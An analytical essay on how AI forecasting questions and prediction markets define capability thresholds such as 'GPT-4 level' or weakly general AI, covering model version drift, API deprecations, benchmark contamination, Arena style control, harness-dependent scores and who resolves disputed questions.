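An older case of the same problem arose in Manifold's AlpacaEval market, where traders asked "Which GPT-4?" One asked whether GPT-4o counted. Another thought Nvidia's Nemotron should already have settled the market, "assuming this means original GPT-4".

By the end of 2024, the name "GPT-4" had covered at least seven versions. Their scores in Epoch's September data range from 121.9 for the GPT-4 of June 2023 to 129.4 for the GPT-4o of November 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 129.0, is above the original GPT-4 (126.2) and the last GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) and about level with GPT-4o. The margins of error are several points wide, so this ranking isn't firm, but traders using different versions as the reference could disagree about whether the market was already decided.

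The lowest score in that range came after an update. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code, but it did better on questions that required combining several facts. The standard for an "at least as capable as GPT-4" question would therefore have been higher on some tasks in March and on others in June. Some change between two tests is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also found that a single version gave different answers when they repeated the questions, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Noise of that size is unlikely to explain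 a fall of 33 percentage points.

OpenAI gave those two versions different dates, so a careful question writer could have specified one. A model name without a date doesn't identify a fixed version, because the developer can redirect it to a newer one. The same review describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name in OpenAI's API (the interface other software uses to access its models). By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This was a change in behaviour rather than ability, but anyone who compared a rival with "GPT-5" in both months would have been comparing it with two systems that behaved differently.

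Even a dated version of a model may change, though the evidence is weak. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which the GPT-4o version dated August 6, 2024 evaluated other AI agents. The measured link between the evaluator and the agents' preferences was strong in all eight runs in May 2026, but exactly zero in all eight runs with the same version in June. The paper calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation". That seems too confident for a single case, since a fault in the experiment's software could also produce exactly zero every time.

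### What the number used to mean

Until GPT-5, the whole numbers in OpenAI's model names had a fairly definite meaning because each step up marked a hundredfold increase in training compute. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch's mid-2026 table lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure labelled "speculative" and only about three times the one for GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is slightly lower than its figure for GPT-5, although Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 probably used more compute. Both figures are too rough to settle which model used more.

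Epoch AI attributes the break to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model skills such as reasoning through a problem. From about September 2024, new techniques made this stage much more productive. Epoch gives the example of a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and estimates that the new techniques could match its performance with only $20 million of pretraining. These figures are rough and leave out the cost of experiments. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time and computing power for the necessary experiments while competitors were catching up. OpenAI used a smaller model instead. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, which would make GPT-5 an exception to the old pattern.

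A forecaster in 2023 who took GPT-5 to mean "GPT-4 with a hundred times the compute" was predicting something that still hadn't happened when OpenAI released a model called GPT-5. Metaculus scored her forecast on the announcement question according to the model's name.

Some OpenAI models also have no GPT number, including o1 and o3, which came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In Epoch's September data, o1 scores 142.7, about five points more than GPT-4.5, which came out two months later. o3 scores 147.1, almost nine-tenths of the way from the original GPT-4's score to GPT-5's. Neither release would have counted in a question that recognised only numbered models.

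This also means that the size of the step to GPT-5 depends on the starting model. It is 24 points from GPT-4, 12 from GPT-4.5 and 3 from o3. If a contract depends on whether a new model succeeds GPT-5 "as GPT-4 had succeeded GPT-3", the resolver must decide which of these steps is the normal one.

Smaller version increments are no better as units of capability. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 added nothing on the index, while the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 added almost 4 points. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, which scores 143.6, 6 points below the GPT-5 of the previous summer and lower than GPT-5 mini. A rival could therefore match a model called GPT-5.5 without having reached the level of the original GPT-5.

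### Do judges expect more over time?

Suppose two panels judge whether the same model is "GPT-5 level", one in August 2025 and the other a year later. The second panel may be harder to impress because its members have spent that year with better systems.

The standard of comparison moves quickly. GPT-4 held the highest ECI for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, about seven different models will lead while a one-year question is open. These figures describe models and don't measure whether anyone judges differently as a result.

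The only evidence about the judges themselves is anecdotal. Rising standards could explain why traders passed over GPT-4.5 in Barnett's markets, and why a Manifold creator called "better" a moving target. But the traders could just as easily have misread the criteria, and the creator was making a prediction about benchmarks. Researchers could test whether judges' standards rise by showing the same answers to judges who had used newer systems and judges who hadn't, then comparing their verdicts. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for forecasting questions.

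Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A judge who remembers GPT-4 mainly as GPT-4o, the version she used last, will set the standard too high. Another judge, who has seen how badly models from 2023 do on current tests, may set it too low. yaroslavvb points out that those older models score so low on the Artificial Analysis index that their order is mostly noise, and almost any recent model would appear to match GPT-4.

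Judges also can't easily refresh their memories of an older model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, four months after its release. It remained available through the API, but that is little help to voters who only use the chat app.

### Dated versions and withdrawn models

In Metaculus' question about "original GPT-4", the word "original" limits the reference to the March 2023 version, excluding the June update, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The label "gpt-5-2025-08-07" does the same for GPT-5, and also excludes the mini, nano and Pro models, which have their own labels. But a date doesn't specify the settings. Epoch has tested that version of GPT-5 at both medium and high reasoning effort, so a question that gives only the date doesn't settle which setting to use.

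A dated version is also useful as a reference only while someone can run it, unless someone recorded the necessary scores in time. OpenAI regularly withdraws old versions from its API. The table's dates for GPT-4.5 and the original GPT-4 come from a user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The date for o1 comes from the tracking site endoflife.date, and the date for GPT-5 comes from OpenAI.

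| Model | Released | Shutdown in the API | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | March 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 3 years |
| o1 | December 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | February 2025 | July 14, 2025 | 4½ months |
| GPT-5, version of August 7, 2025 | August 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |

Many forecasting questions run longer than that. If the Metaculus question with a 2027 deadline had not resolved early, it would have stayed open for many months when nobody could run the original GPT-4 alongside a new candidate through the ordinary API.

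OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three for a specialised variant, but it may retire a preview with as little as two weeks' notice. It may also sell some developers dedicated access to a model after shutting it down. A platform with a large budget could perhaps buy that access, but a Manifold creator is unlikely to.

The undated model name doesn't remain available as a substitute for the dated one. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company told developers on June 11, 2026 that it would remove older GPT-5 and o3 versions. In *Clarification needed*, another forum thread, a developer asked whether the plain name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working afterwards and, if so, which model it would point to. OpenAI's later list gives the same shutdown date for the dated and undated names. OpenAI's recommended replacement for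 GPT-5 has also changed. A reply in the thread quotes the list as recommending GPT-5.5, but by November 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A resolver who used the official replacement would therefore have had a different reference model depending on the month.

Once a model is no longer available, nobody can run it on newer tests, so only its recorded scores remain. The ECI partly gets around this by linking old and new models through others that took both old and new tests, but the link is imprecise. In the September data, the 90% interval for the original GPT-4 is about 9 points wide, compared with 2 for GPT-5.1. Part of the difference arises because Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150, which narrows the intervals of models close to it.

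Withdrawal also makes it harder to check whether a version changed while it was in use. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-4o version from the evaluator experiment on January 14, 2027. After that, outside researchers will probably be unable to repeat the runs and find out whether the model or the software caused the zeros. But anyone with enough hardware and a copy of an open-weight reference such as Llama 3.1 405B can still test it years from now, whatever Meta does with the name.

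## Benchmark scores and test lists as definitions

A model's scores stay on record after its developer withdraws it, so a question writer can define a level by a score instead of by the model. The writer picks a benchmark and uses the reference model's score as the threshold, and any later model that reaches that score counts as having reached the level. Nobody has to run the two systems side by side, and the threshold stays fixed. But the score indicates the level only as long as models need the relevant ability to score that high. Scores also depend on how people run the test and how the benchmark's owner calculates the results, and sometimes nobody publishes a score.

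### "GPT-4 level" as 86.4%

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it. Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024* used that score to define "GPT-4 level." Daniel Kokotajlo, who had his own market on whether a "GPT4 or better model" would be available for download by the end of 2024, thought the two questions were pretty much equivalent, and the creator of the MMLU market agreed.

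One trader objected that a model had "technically" done it already, "through clear data contamination". Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so the model can repeat answers it has seen. The trader linked to a post by LMSYS, the group that started the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, about beating GPT-4 with a model of 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

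The trader asked whether evidence of contamination would disqualify a model, a case the criteria didn't cover. If contaminated scores count, anyone who holds YES shares can train a small model on the test and collect the payout. If they don't count, the resolver has to find out what data a developer trained on, and few developers publish that.

The creator's purpose would have helped settle this market. He counted leaked weights and research-only releases as open source because the question was about malicious use and proliferation. Memorising MMLU doesn't make a small model more dangerous, so by the spirit of the market such a model shouldn't count, even though it would meet the threshold.

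### Two scores out of three

The Manifold market on whether Meta would outperform GPT-4, which resolved YES with one of its three scores missing, had a more exact rule than its resolution suggests. Under Manifold's criteria, Meta's model needed a higher average than GPT-4 across the three benchmarks. GPT-4's scores of 0.953, 0.864 and 0.963 add up to 2.780. Llama 3.1 405B's two published scores add up to 1.855, so to draw level it needed

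2.780 − 1.855 = 0.925

on the third benchmark, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending for a passage. GPT-4 had scored 0.953. Llama could therefore have done almost three points worse than GPT-4 on HellaSwag and still won, and the creator could have considered whether it was likely to have done worse than that. Instead the creator left the benchmark out, having found no reliable third-party result either.

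The criteria also specified "few-shot" scores, for which the model sees a few worked examples before each question. Meta's figures were "zero-shot", without examples, and on MMLU its model also reasoned step by step before answering. Examples and reasoning both usually raise scores, so it isn't obvious which model the mismatch favoured, and Llama led on MMLU by only 2.2 points. The verdict was probably right, because human voters also rated Llama higher. But traders who expected the creator to calculate the result from the criteria were actually betting on the creator's overall impression.

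### An annulled question about China

Lawrence (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters about a similar threshold on MMLU in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*, in the week OpenAI released GPT-4. The question drew 64 forecasters and was due to stay open until June 2029, but Metaculus annulled it on September 7, 2025. The community's median date was May 26, 2025, so forecasters had put more than half of their probability on dates that had already passed by the time of the annulment.

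Metaculus does not appear to have published a reason for the annulment. An annulment suggests a flaw in the question, which may have been the words "few-shot". If Chinese developers reported MMLU under other settings, as Meta did, or moved on to harder tests, one of their models could have been far better than GPT-4 without a score that met the criteria. This is a guess, but it would explain why Metaculus neither picked a date nor waited until 2029.

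Forecasting questions about MMLU scores can resolve easily when they are short and comparative. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab* (2024) asked which lab's public model would have the highest MMLU score on that date. The question opened nine months earlier and resolved to OpenAI on the day.

### Style control and the Arena contracts

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, produces scores continuously, so a market that relies on it doesn't have to wait for a developer to report anything. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena uses the votes to estimate a strength for each model. In the statistical model it uses, called Bradley–Terry, the probability that model A beats model B is

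P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two strengths. After rescaling, these are the Arena scores.

Prediction markets use benchmark scores and test lists to decide which company has the "best" or "top" AI model. Struct's *Which company has the best AI model end of May* reproduces a contract for May 31, 2026 that drew 10,893 traders and about $6 million in volume.

Voters also respond to presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured how much by adding style to the formula, so that a − b becomes

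a − b + g × z.

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, and g is the estimated weight voters give it. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens produce a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens produce 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Headings, bold type and lists have their own weights, but length mattered most. The strengths that remain after this adjustment are the "style control" scores.

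With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. Neither ranking is simply correct, because voters may like a long answer for explaining the reasoning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate such explanation from padding.

Style control began as an option that visitors could switch on. By the autumn of 2025, contract writers were calling it the default. Real-money contracts from 2025 and 2026 handle it in different ways:

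| Contract | Figure that decides it | Style control |
|---|---|---|
| An open-source model in the top three by December 31, 2025 | Arena score | Not specified |
| Companies that reach first place by December 31, 2025 | Arena score | Off |
| Leading company on September 30, 2025 | Arena score | On ("default") |
| Leading company on December 31, 2025 | Arena score | On ("default") |
| Leading company on May 31, 2026 | Arena rank, then score | Off |
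| Leading company on June 30, 2026 | Score in one copy, rank in another | On |

The first of these, Accrue's *Will an open-source AI model become Top 3 this year*, was the most exposed to a change in the default table because it didn't specify which table to use. The choice could affect the outcome, since Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third place when Li and colleagues applied style control to the Arena's harder prompts. It is unclear whether the change of default altered the payout on this contract or any other.

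Contracts that named a setting were protected from the switch, but they did not all name the same one. Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year* required "style control unchecked", while Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* required it on, as Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30* had done for an earlier date. A trader who correctly predicted which company voters would prefer at the end of 2025 could have won on one December contract and lost on the other. The non-default table remained popular with traders. The $6 million contract used it, although LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* still described the style-controlled table as the default in late October 2026.

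Even when a contract names the setting, LMArena can change the rest of its method. In July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began discarding about 10% of votes because they came from over-represented prompts, and removed others in which users had tried to make a model reveal its identity. Later that month it reweighted the votes, which widened the margins of error and produced more tied ranks. Several of these contracts break ties alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI in a tie.

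Accrue's June 2026 contract, *Which company has top AI model end of June*, awards the win to the company with the highest "arena score". Another copy of the contract, *Which company has top AI model end of June* (2025), awards it to the company with the highest "arena rank". When tied ranks were common, the two wordings could have needed different tie-breaks. Arena has since given every model a unique rank based on its score, so both wordings now select the same company.

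Arena changed how it calculated its scores in the final weeks of the $6 million contract. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on May 12, 2026 the site began counting votes from a new source, ordinary chats that it had converted into contests between two models. These chats had longer and harder prompts, and their votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases. It warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind over the following month, and the contract's deadline fell in the middle of that month. The shift may have been too small to affect the winner, but traders had to allow for it.

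Developers can also tailor a model to the voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that it had customised for human preference. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that the site would add the publicly released version (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too* later controlled for tone and emoji as well as style, and the customised Llama dropped in rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies tested models privately on the Arena and published only selected scores. If a company tests ten similar variants and publishes the best result, some of that result is luck, and a contract on the highest score rewards that luck.

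### One model, two scores

A benchmark run also needs a harness, the software and settings that connect the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026.

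The lower score comes from the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline figures differ in one other way, since Astra ran at maximum reasoning effort for the first and at "high", two settings below the maximum, for the second. ARC Prize's full results separate the two effects:

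| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 35.9 points. The change in effort accounts for only 1.3 points of the headline gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

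Suppose a question had asked whether any model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Astra falls far short with the Standard harness but passes easily with the adapter. Someone writing the question in the spring would have had little reason to specify which setup counted. As late as July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) still referred to "the official harness" and contrasted it with the company's own. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists both kinds of result, with labels, so a question that cites only the leaderboard leaves the choice to the resolver.

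Either score is reasonable to use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is closer to what a customer can get from the product. The mistake is to compare a score from one with a score from the other. Many outlets did this when they compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage did the same. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

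### Four tests for "weakly general AI"

A question writer can reduce the dependence on any one score by requiring a system to pass several different tests. The best-known example is Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which about 1,700 people had forecast on Metaculus by October 2025. The question has also appeared under a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. One system has to do all of the following:

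1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for human-like chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the WinoGrande benchmark.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
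4. Learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can only interpret by understanding the situation. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if the last word were "small", "it" would mean the suitcase. Anyone can quickly run WinoGrande, a public data set of similar sentences, on a current model. OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, slightly under the threshold, so the models of 2026 will probably reach it. A strict resolver might still question whether a public data set remains "robust" once its questions have circulated for years.

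The SAT score is even easier to reach. A score of 600 out of 800 was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4. The limit on training data is much harder to satisfy. Language models learn from a large part of the public web, which contains many SAT papers, and developers seldom disclose enough for an outsider to count the exams. A literal reading of this condition could disqualify almost every leading model, however good at mathematics. A developer could train a model without the exams but would have little commercial reason to.

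In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to find keys, avoid enemies and time jumps through a series of rooms. The 100-hour limit makes the game a test of how quickly a system learns by ruling out programs that need years of practice. It is unclear whether anyone has tried to meet this condition with a current general-purpose model. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging, because with the adapter it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But unlike Montezuma's Revenge, those games wait for the player's next move. A current model may also have read descriptions of all 24 rooms, and the criteria limit its hours of play but don't mention what it has read.

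Metaculus also requires that "a single unified software system" pass all four tests. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays the game. This is meant to exclude a chatbot, a mathematics program and a game-playing program merely packaged together.

In 2020 that was a fairly clear line, but today's models can write their own specialised programs while they work. When ARC Prize gave Astra access to a code sandbox, Astra wrote separate programs for navigating a maze, fighting and tracking patrols, all for one game. ARC Prize regards the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It is harder to say whether the two also form a "single unified" system. One argument for this is that the same model wrote the tools and can explain them. One against is that a person could still assemble a system from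 specialised parts and use a language model to explain them.

### The end of the Loebner Prize

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, since a judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it. The post also reconstructs the format of the contest's finals from archived pages, with four judges, four programs and four human participants. In each of four rounds, a judge exchanged messages with one program and one person for 25 minutes and then had to tell them apart. A program that fooled half the judges would win the silver medal. None ever did, and the annual winners received bronze.

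The post notes that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If it is indistinguishable from a person and each judge effectively tosses a coin, the probability that it fools at least two judges out of four is

(6 + 4 + 1) / 16 = 69%.

Under these rules, a perfect imitation of a human would fail a single contest almost a third of the time and would win three in a row only about 33% of the time, so it couldn't meet the question's requirement to pass "reliably". A resolver would have to decide what "reliably" means or assume a larger panel.

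A program also has to hide what it knows. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, gives the example of a judge asking for the population of Norway. An exact answer would give the program away, and "no idea" would be more convincing. A developer could probably train a model to do this, but the version it sells to the public would fail.

The contest last took place in this form in 2018. In 2019 the organisers replaced the judging format with a public exhibition that had no human competitors, and visitors knew they were talking to programs. By 2020 the prize was reportedly defunct. The "weakly general AI" question opened in January of that year, so one of its four tests lost its organiser around the time forecasting began.

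The criteria require a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so another organisation could stage an equivalent. It would have to recruit capable judges and human participants, and settle details that the old contest left unclear, such as whether judges could know the participants personally. It would also need a stricter format than that of a 2014 event, where a third of the judges thought that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, was human, and the organiser considered this a pass. A third would not have been enough under the silver-medal rule.

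Metaculus also ran a question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which opened in September 2021, after the contest had apparently ended. Five people forecast on it, with a median of July 2031 and only 0.5% on dates after 2100. They were evidently estimating when an AI would be good enough, and gave almost no weight to the possibility that no contest would be held. The question resolved as Ambiguous, perhaps because the staff were unsure whether the prize had ended for good. Annulled would seem to fit better under Metaculus' current definitions, since the question relied on an assumption that failed.

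### The current median and the stricter question

The "weakly general AI" question was still open on July 26, 2026. Metaculus' list of AGI questions that day showed a median forecast of August 23, 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. The median had been April 19, 2027, at the end of August 2025, so it moved sixteen months later in eleven months, during a period of rapid progress in AI.

Much of that movement could have come from time passing without a resolution. The August 2025 Metaculus forecast put a quarter of the probability before January 9, 2026 and another quarter after June 5, 2030. Once January 2026 had passed, the early quarter was gone. The median of the remaining 75% is the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5%, somewhere between April 2027 and June 2030. A forecaster who had learned nothing else would have moved her median into that range, and August 2028 is well inside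 it. But forecasters had also learned a good deal about how fast AI was improving, and if ability were the main obstacle, they should have moved the date earlier. One explanation is that they doubted anyone would run the missing tests, though the median alone can't show what they were thinking.

Metaculus has a stricter question about the "first general AI system", with four tests of its own. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car from written instructions, average 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. As in the other question, it must be one unified system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria.

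The robot makes this question much harder, but its Turing test is easier to settle. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider it well designed, so the question doesn't depend on the format of a particular contest. The question resolves on a demonstration of all four abilities, a confident and credible statement by the developer, or a majority vote of a small committee, whichever comes first. MMLU raises some older problems again, because the criteria don't mention contamination or say whether the model may see examples or reason before it answers.

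The median for the stricter question was September 2032 in the copy Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, and October 2032 in July. That is about four years later than the median for "weakly general AI", although the two titles differ by little more than one adverb. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* worries that even this version is too weak, because a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself could pass all the tests. Seven traders put the chance at 76% that the creator won't be comfortable applying the term AGI to the system that resolves the Metaculus question.

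## Who decides when the criteria need judgement

Metaculus' stricter question about general AI lets a small committee vote if nobody runs the question's four tests. Other questions leave the decision to their author, the platform's staff, a panel of experts or, on Polymarket, the holders of a cryptocurrency token. These people see different evidence, combine their views by different rules and have different reasons to care about the answer, so forecasters need to know who will decide as well as what the criteria require.

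### The question's author

On Manifold, a market's creator writes the criteria, answers traders' questions in the comments and normally resolves the market. Moderators can step in when a creator disappears or makes an obvious mistake, but a trader who dislikes a ruling usually has to persuade the person who made it. Creators may trade in their own markets unless they promise not to.

Jacob Pfau made that promise for his market on whether an AI system would out-forecast the Metaculus community before 2026. He would have to set the payout himself if no system had done so and no negative result had come out in the last quarter of 2025. The payout would then depend on his credence, or degree of belief, that an existing system could have won.

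Pfau filled in the details in the comments on Manifold. He proposed the allowance of four months' work by one engineer and said he would add it if nobody objected within a week. When a trader asked whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) was allowed, he accepted a limited amount. He also suggested requiring the AI to win on average over at least half of Metaculus' questions. A trader asked what that meant, and Pfau conceded that his original wording implied all of them. The final text refers to all yes-or-no questions. Consulting traders before amending the contract is considerate, but it only protects those who read the comments.

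In October 2025 the market stood at 47%. If a negative result meant NO, as the wording implies, the price combined two different forecasts:

price = P(an AI wins) + P(no clear result) × Pfau's expected credence.

Very different beliefs therefore lead to the same price.

| Chance that an AI wins | Chance of a negative result | Chance of no clear result | Pfau's expected credence | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
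| 5% | 5% | 90% | 47% | 47% |
| 5% | 45% | 50% | 84% | 47% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 28% | 47% |

One trader bought NO, thinking that an AI could beat the community in principle but that it wasn't clear anyone would do it in practice. That would be sensible in an ordinary market, but under this market's fallback, a system that could have won but never got the chance would have raised the payout. The trader may have overlooked the fallback or expected a negative result.

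Pfau's promise removed his financial motive to favour one side, but he could still see the price, and most of the people arguing with him about the criteria had bet play money on the answer. He later wrote that he regretted the promise and linked to a paper on forecasting with language models, presumably because the paper made YES look underpriced. Barnett can give his Twitter followers part of the decision by polling them, but he chooses whether to hold the poll.

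### Platform staff

Metaculus's guidelines, as of November 2024, tell question writers not to give themselves or anyone else in the community the authority to resolve a question. Community Moderators, who are volunteers elected by other users, review new questions and mediate disagreements about resolutions, but only administrators can enter a resolution.

Metaculus also rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers them important enough. That is long enough to check a model's name, but not to make a comparison like the one between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, with its missing and mismatched scores. The limit is reasonable for a platform that handles thousands of questions, but it favours questions about names and leaderboards over questions about ability.

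When a question's criteria turn out to be unclear, Metaculus considers fairness to forecasters first, which often means not scoring the question. People who wanted to know whether AI had reached the level then don't get an answer from it.

Allowing a question to be annulled can also distort the forecasts. Suppose Metaculus asked whether any company secretly had a model better than GPT-5 on a given date. A leak could show that the answer was yes, but no search could show that it was no. If staff would annul the question if no leak appeared, a forecaster would lose nothing by predicting 99%, because her forecast would be scored only if the answer was yes. Metaculus accepts questions that require more proof for one answer than for the other, as long as there is a clear way to resolve them either way.

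Forecasters can appeal by tagging the administrators in a comment. It is best to appeal early, because Metaculus demands stronger evidence for complaints about a resolution it has already entered, and for complaints about the criteria that nobody raised before the question closed. It may re-resolve a question if the original decision was wrong "given the information available at the time". By that standard, a resolution might stand even if evidence emerged a year later that a model had trained on a benchmark's questions, because nobody knew this when the staff decided.

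If the staff judge a source to be defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question rules this out. Replacing a retired AI benchmark is harder than replacing one copy of a government statistic with another, because it requires a judgement about capability: the staff must decide which newer test measures the same ability at the same difficulty.

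### Named councils

Metaculus uses resolution councils to reduce the chance of an ambiguous resolution, and reserves them for questions that it thinks could be in the top 1% on the platform by impact. The criteria list the council's members, who choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria. Almost any question has a best-fitting answer, even when a strict reading gives none, so a council can resolve questions that the staff might otherwise have to annul.

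Because the council members' names are public, forecasters can study what the members have written about AI and how strict they are likely to be. Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable, though, so a different judge may decide the question. Its FAQ entry on councils has no voting rule for when members disagree.

In August 2019, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber's organisation Parallel Forecast launched a more ambitious version, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and any forecasting project could ask them to settle a question. The organisers wanted to enable forecasts of things that ordinary criteria handle badly.

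Their main example was a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened under other circumstances. In the example, someone predicts in 2000 that by 2020 an AI will play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The organisers thought the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go in this way, would very plausibly have been enough. But nobody had built the Othello player, so strictly speaking the prediction was wrong. A careful forecaster in 2000 would have spent her time estimating whether researchers would take an interest in Othello instead of the more interesting question of how fast AI would improve.

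The organisers noticed the same problem in a question about the video game Angry Birds. Programs competed at the game every year, but few people seemed interested and results had declined in some years. Forecasting superhuman play therefore mostly meant forecasting whether anyone with enough money and skill would enter. The "weakly general AI" question has a similar weakness now that nobody runs the Loebner Prize.

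The organisers addressed this by asking experts whether they were more than 95% confident that someone could build the system with 2020 technology and a stated budget. Forecasters then have to predict how the experts will assess an experiment that never took place, rather than whether anyone will try to build the system. Pfau's market used the same method with one judge and no confidence threshold.

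The council was also meant to judge whether new results were comparable with old ones, for example if researchers switched to a different benchmark or the makers of the video game Dota 2 released a new version. Its members could interpret terms such as "hard-coded domain knowledge" and judge how plausible a research programme looked. For questions about plausibility, the organisers wanted evaluators whose opinions reflected something real and were generally harder to forecast than the underlying event, so that forecasters would do better to study the research than the judges.

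### How the 2019 council was supposed to work

A project that wanted a verdict had to submit its request in the exact words the judges would read, and its forecasters had to know that wording so that both groups would answer the same question. The organisers promised to reply within a week on whether the council could take the case. They might also prepare a briefing for the judges before the decision. Forecasters would find the briefing harder to anticipate than the wording, because the organisers would prepare it later and could choose which results to include.

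The plan was for the council to have at least five members at first and perhaps twenty or more later. They would come from different organisations and fields and have at least the experience of a PhD student. About once a quarter, each member would spend an hour looking over a batch of questions and later two hours settling them, for a symbolic fee. With five members, that is 15 hours a batch, so a batch would need at least 60 questions to stay within Metaculus' limit of 15 minutes of staff time per question.

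For yes-or-no questions, the members would decide by majority vote, without having to give reasons. The organisers called this the only fair rule for choosing between two answers. That claim is based on a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that with two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one more vote break a tie.

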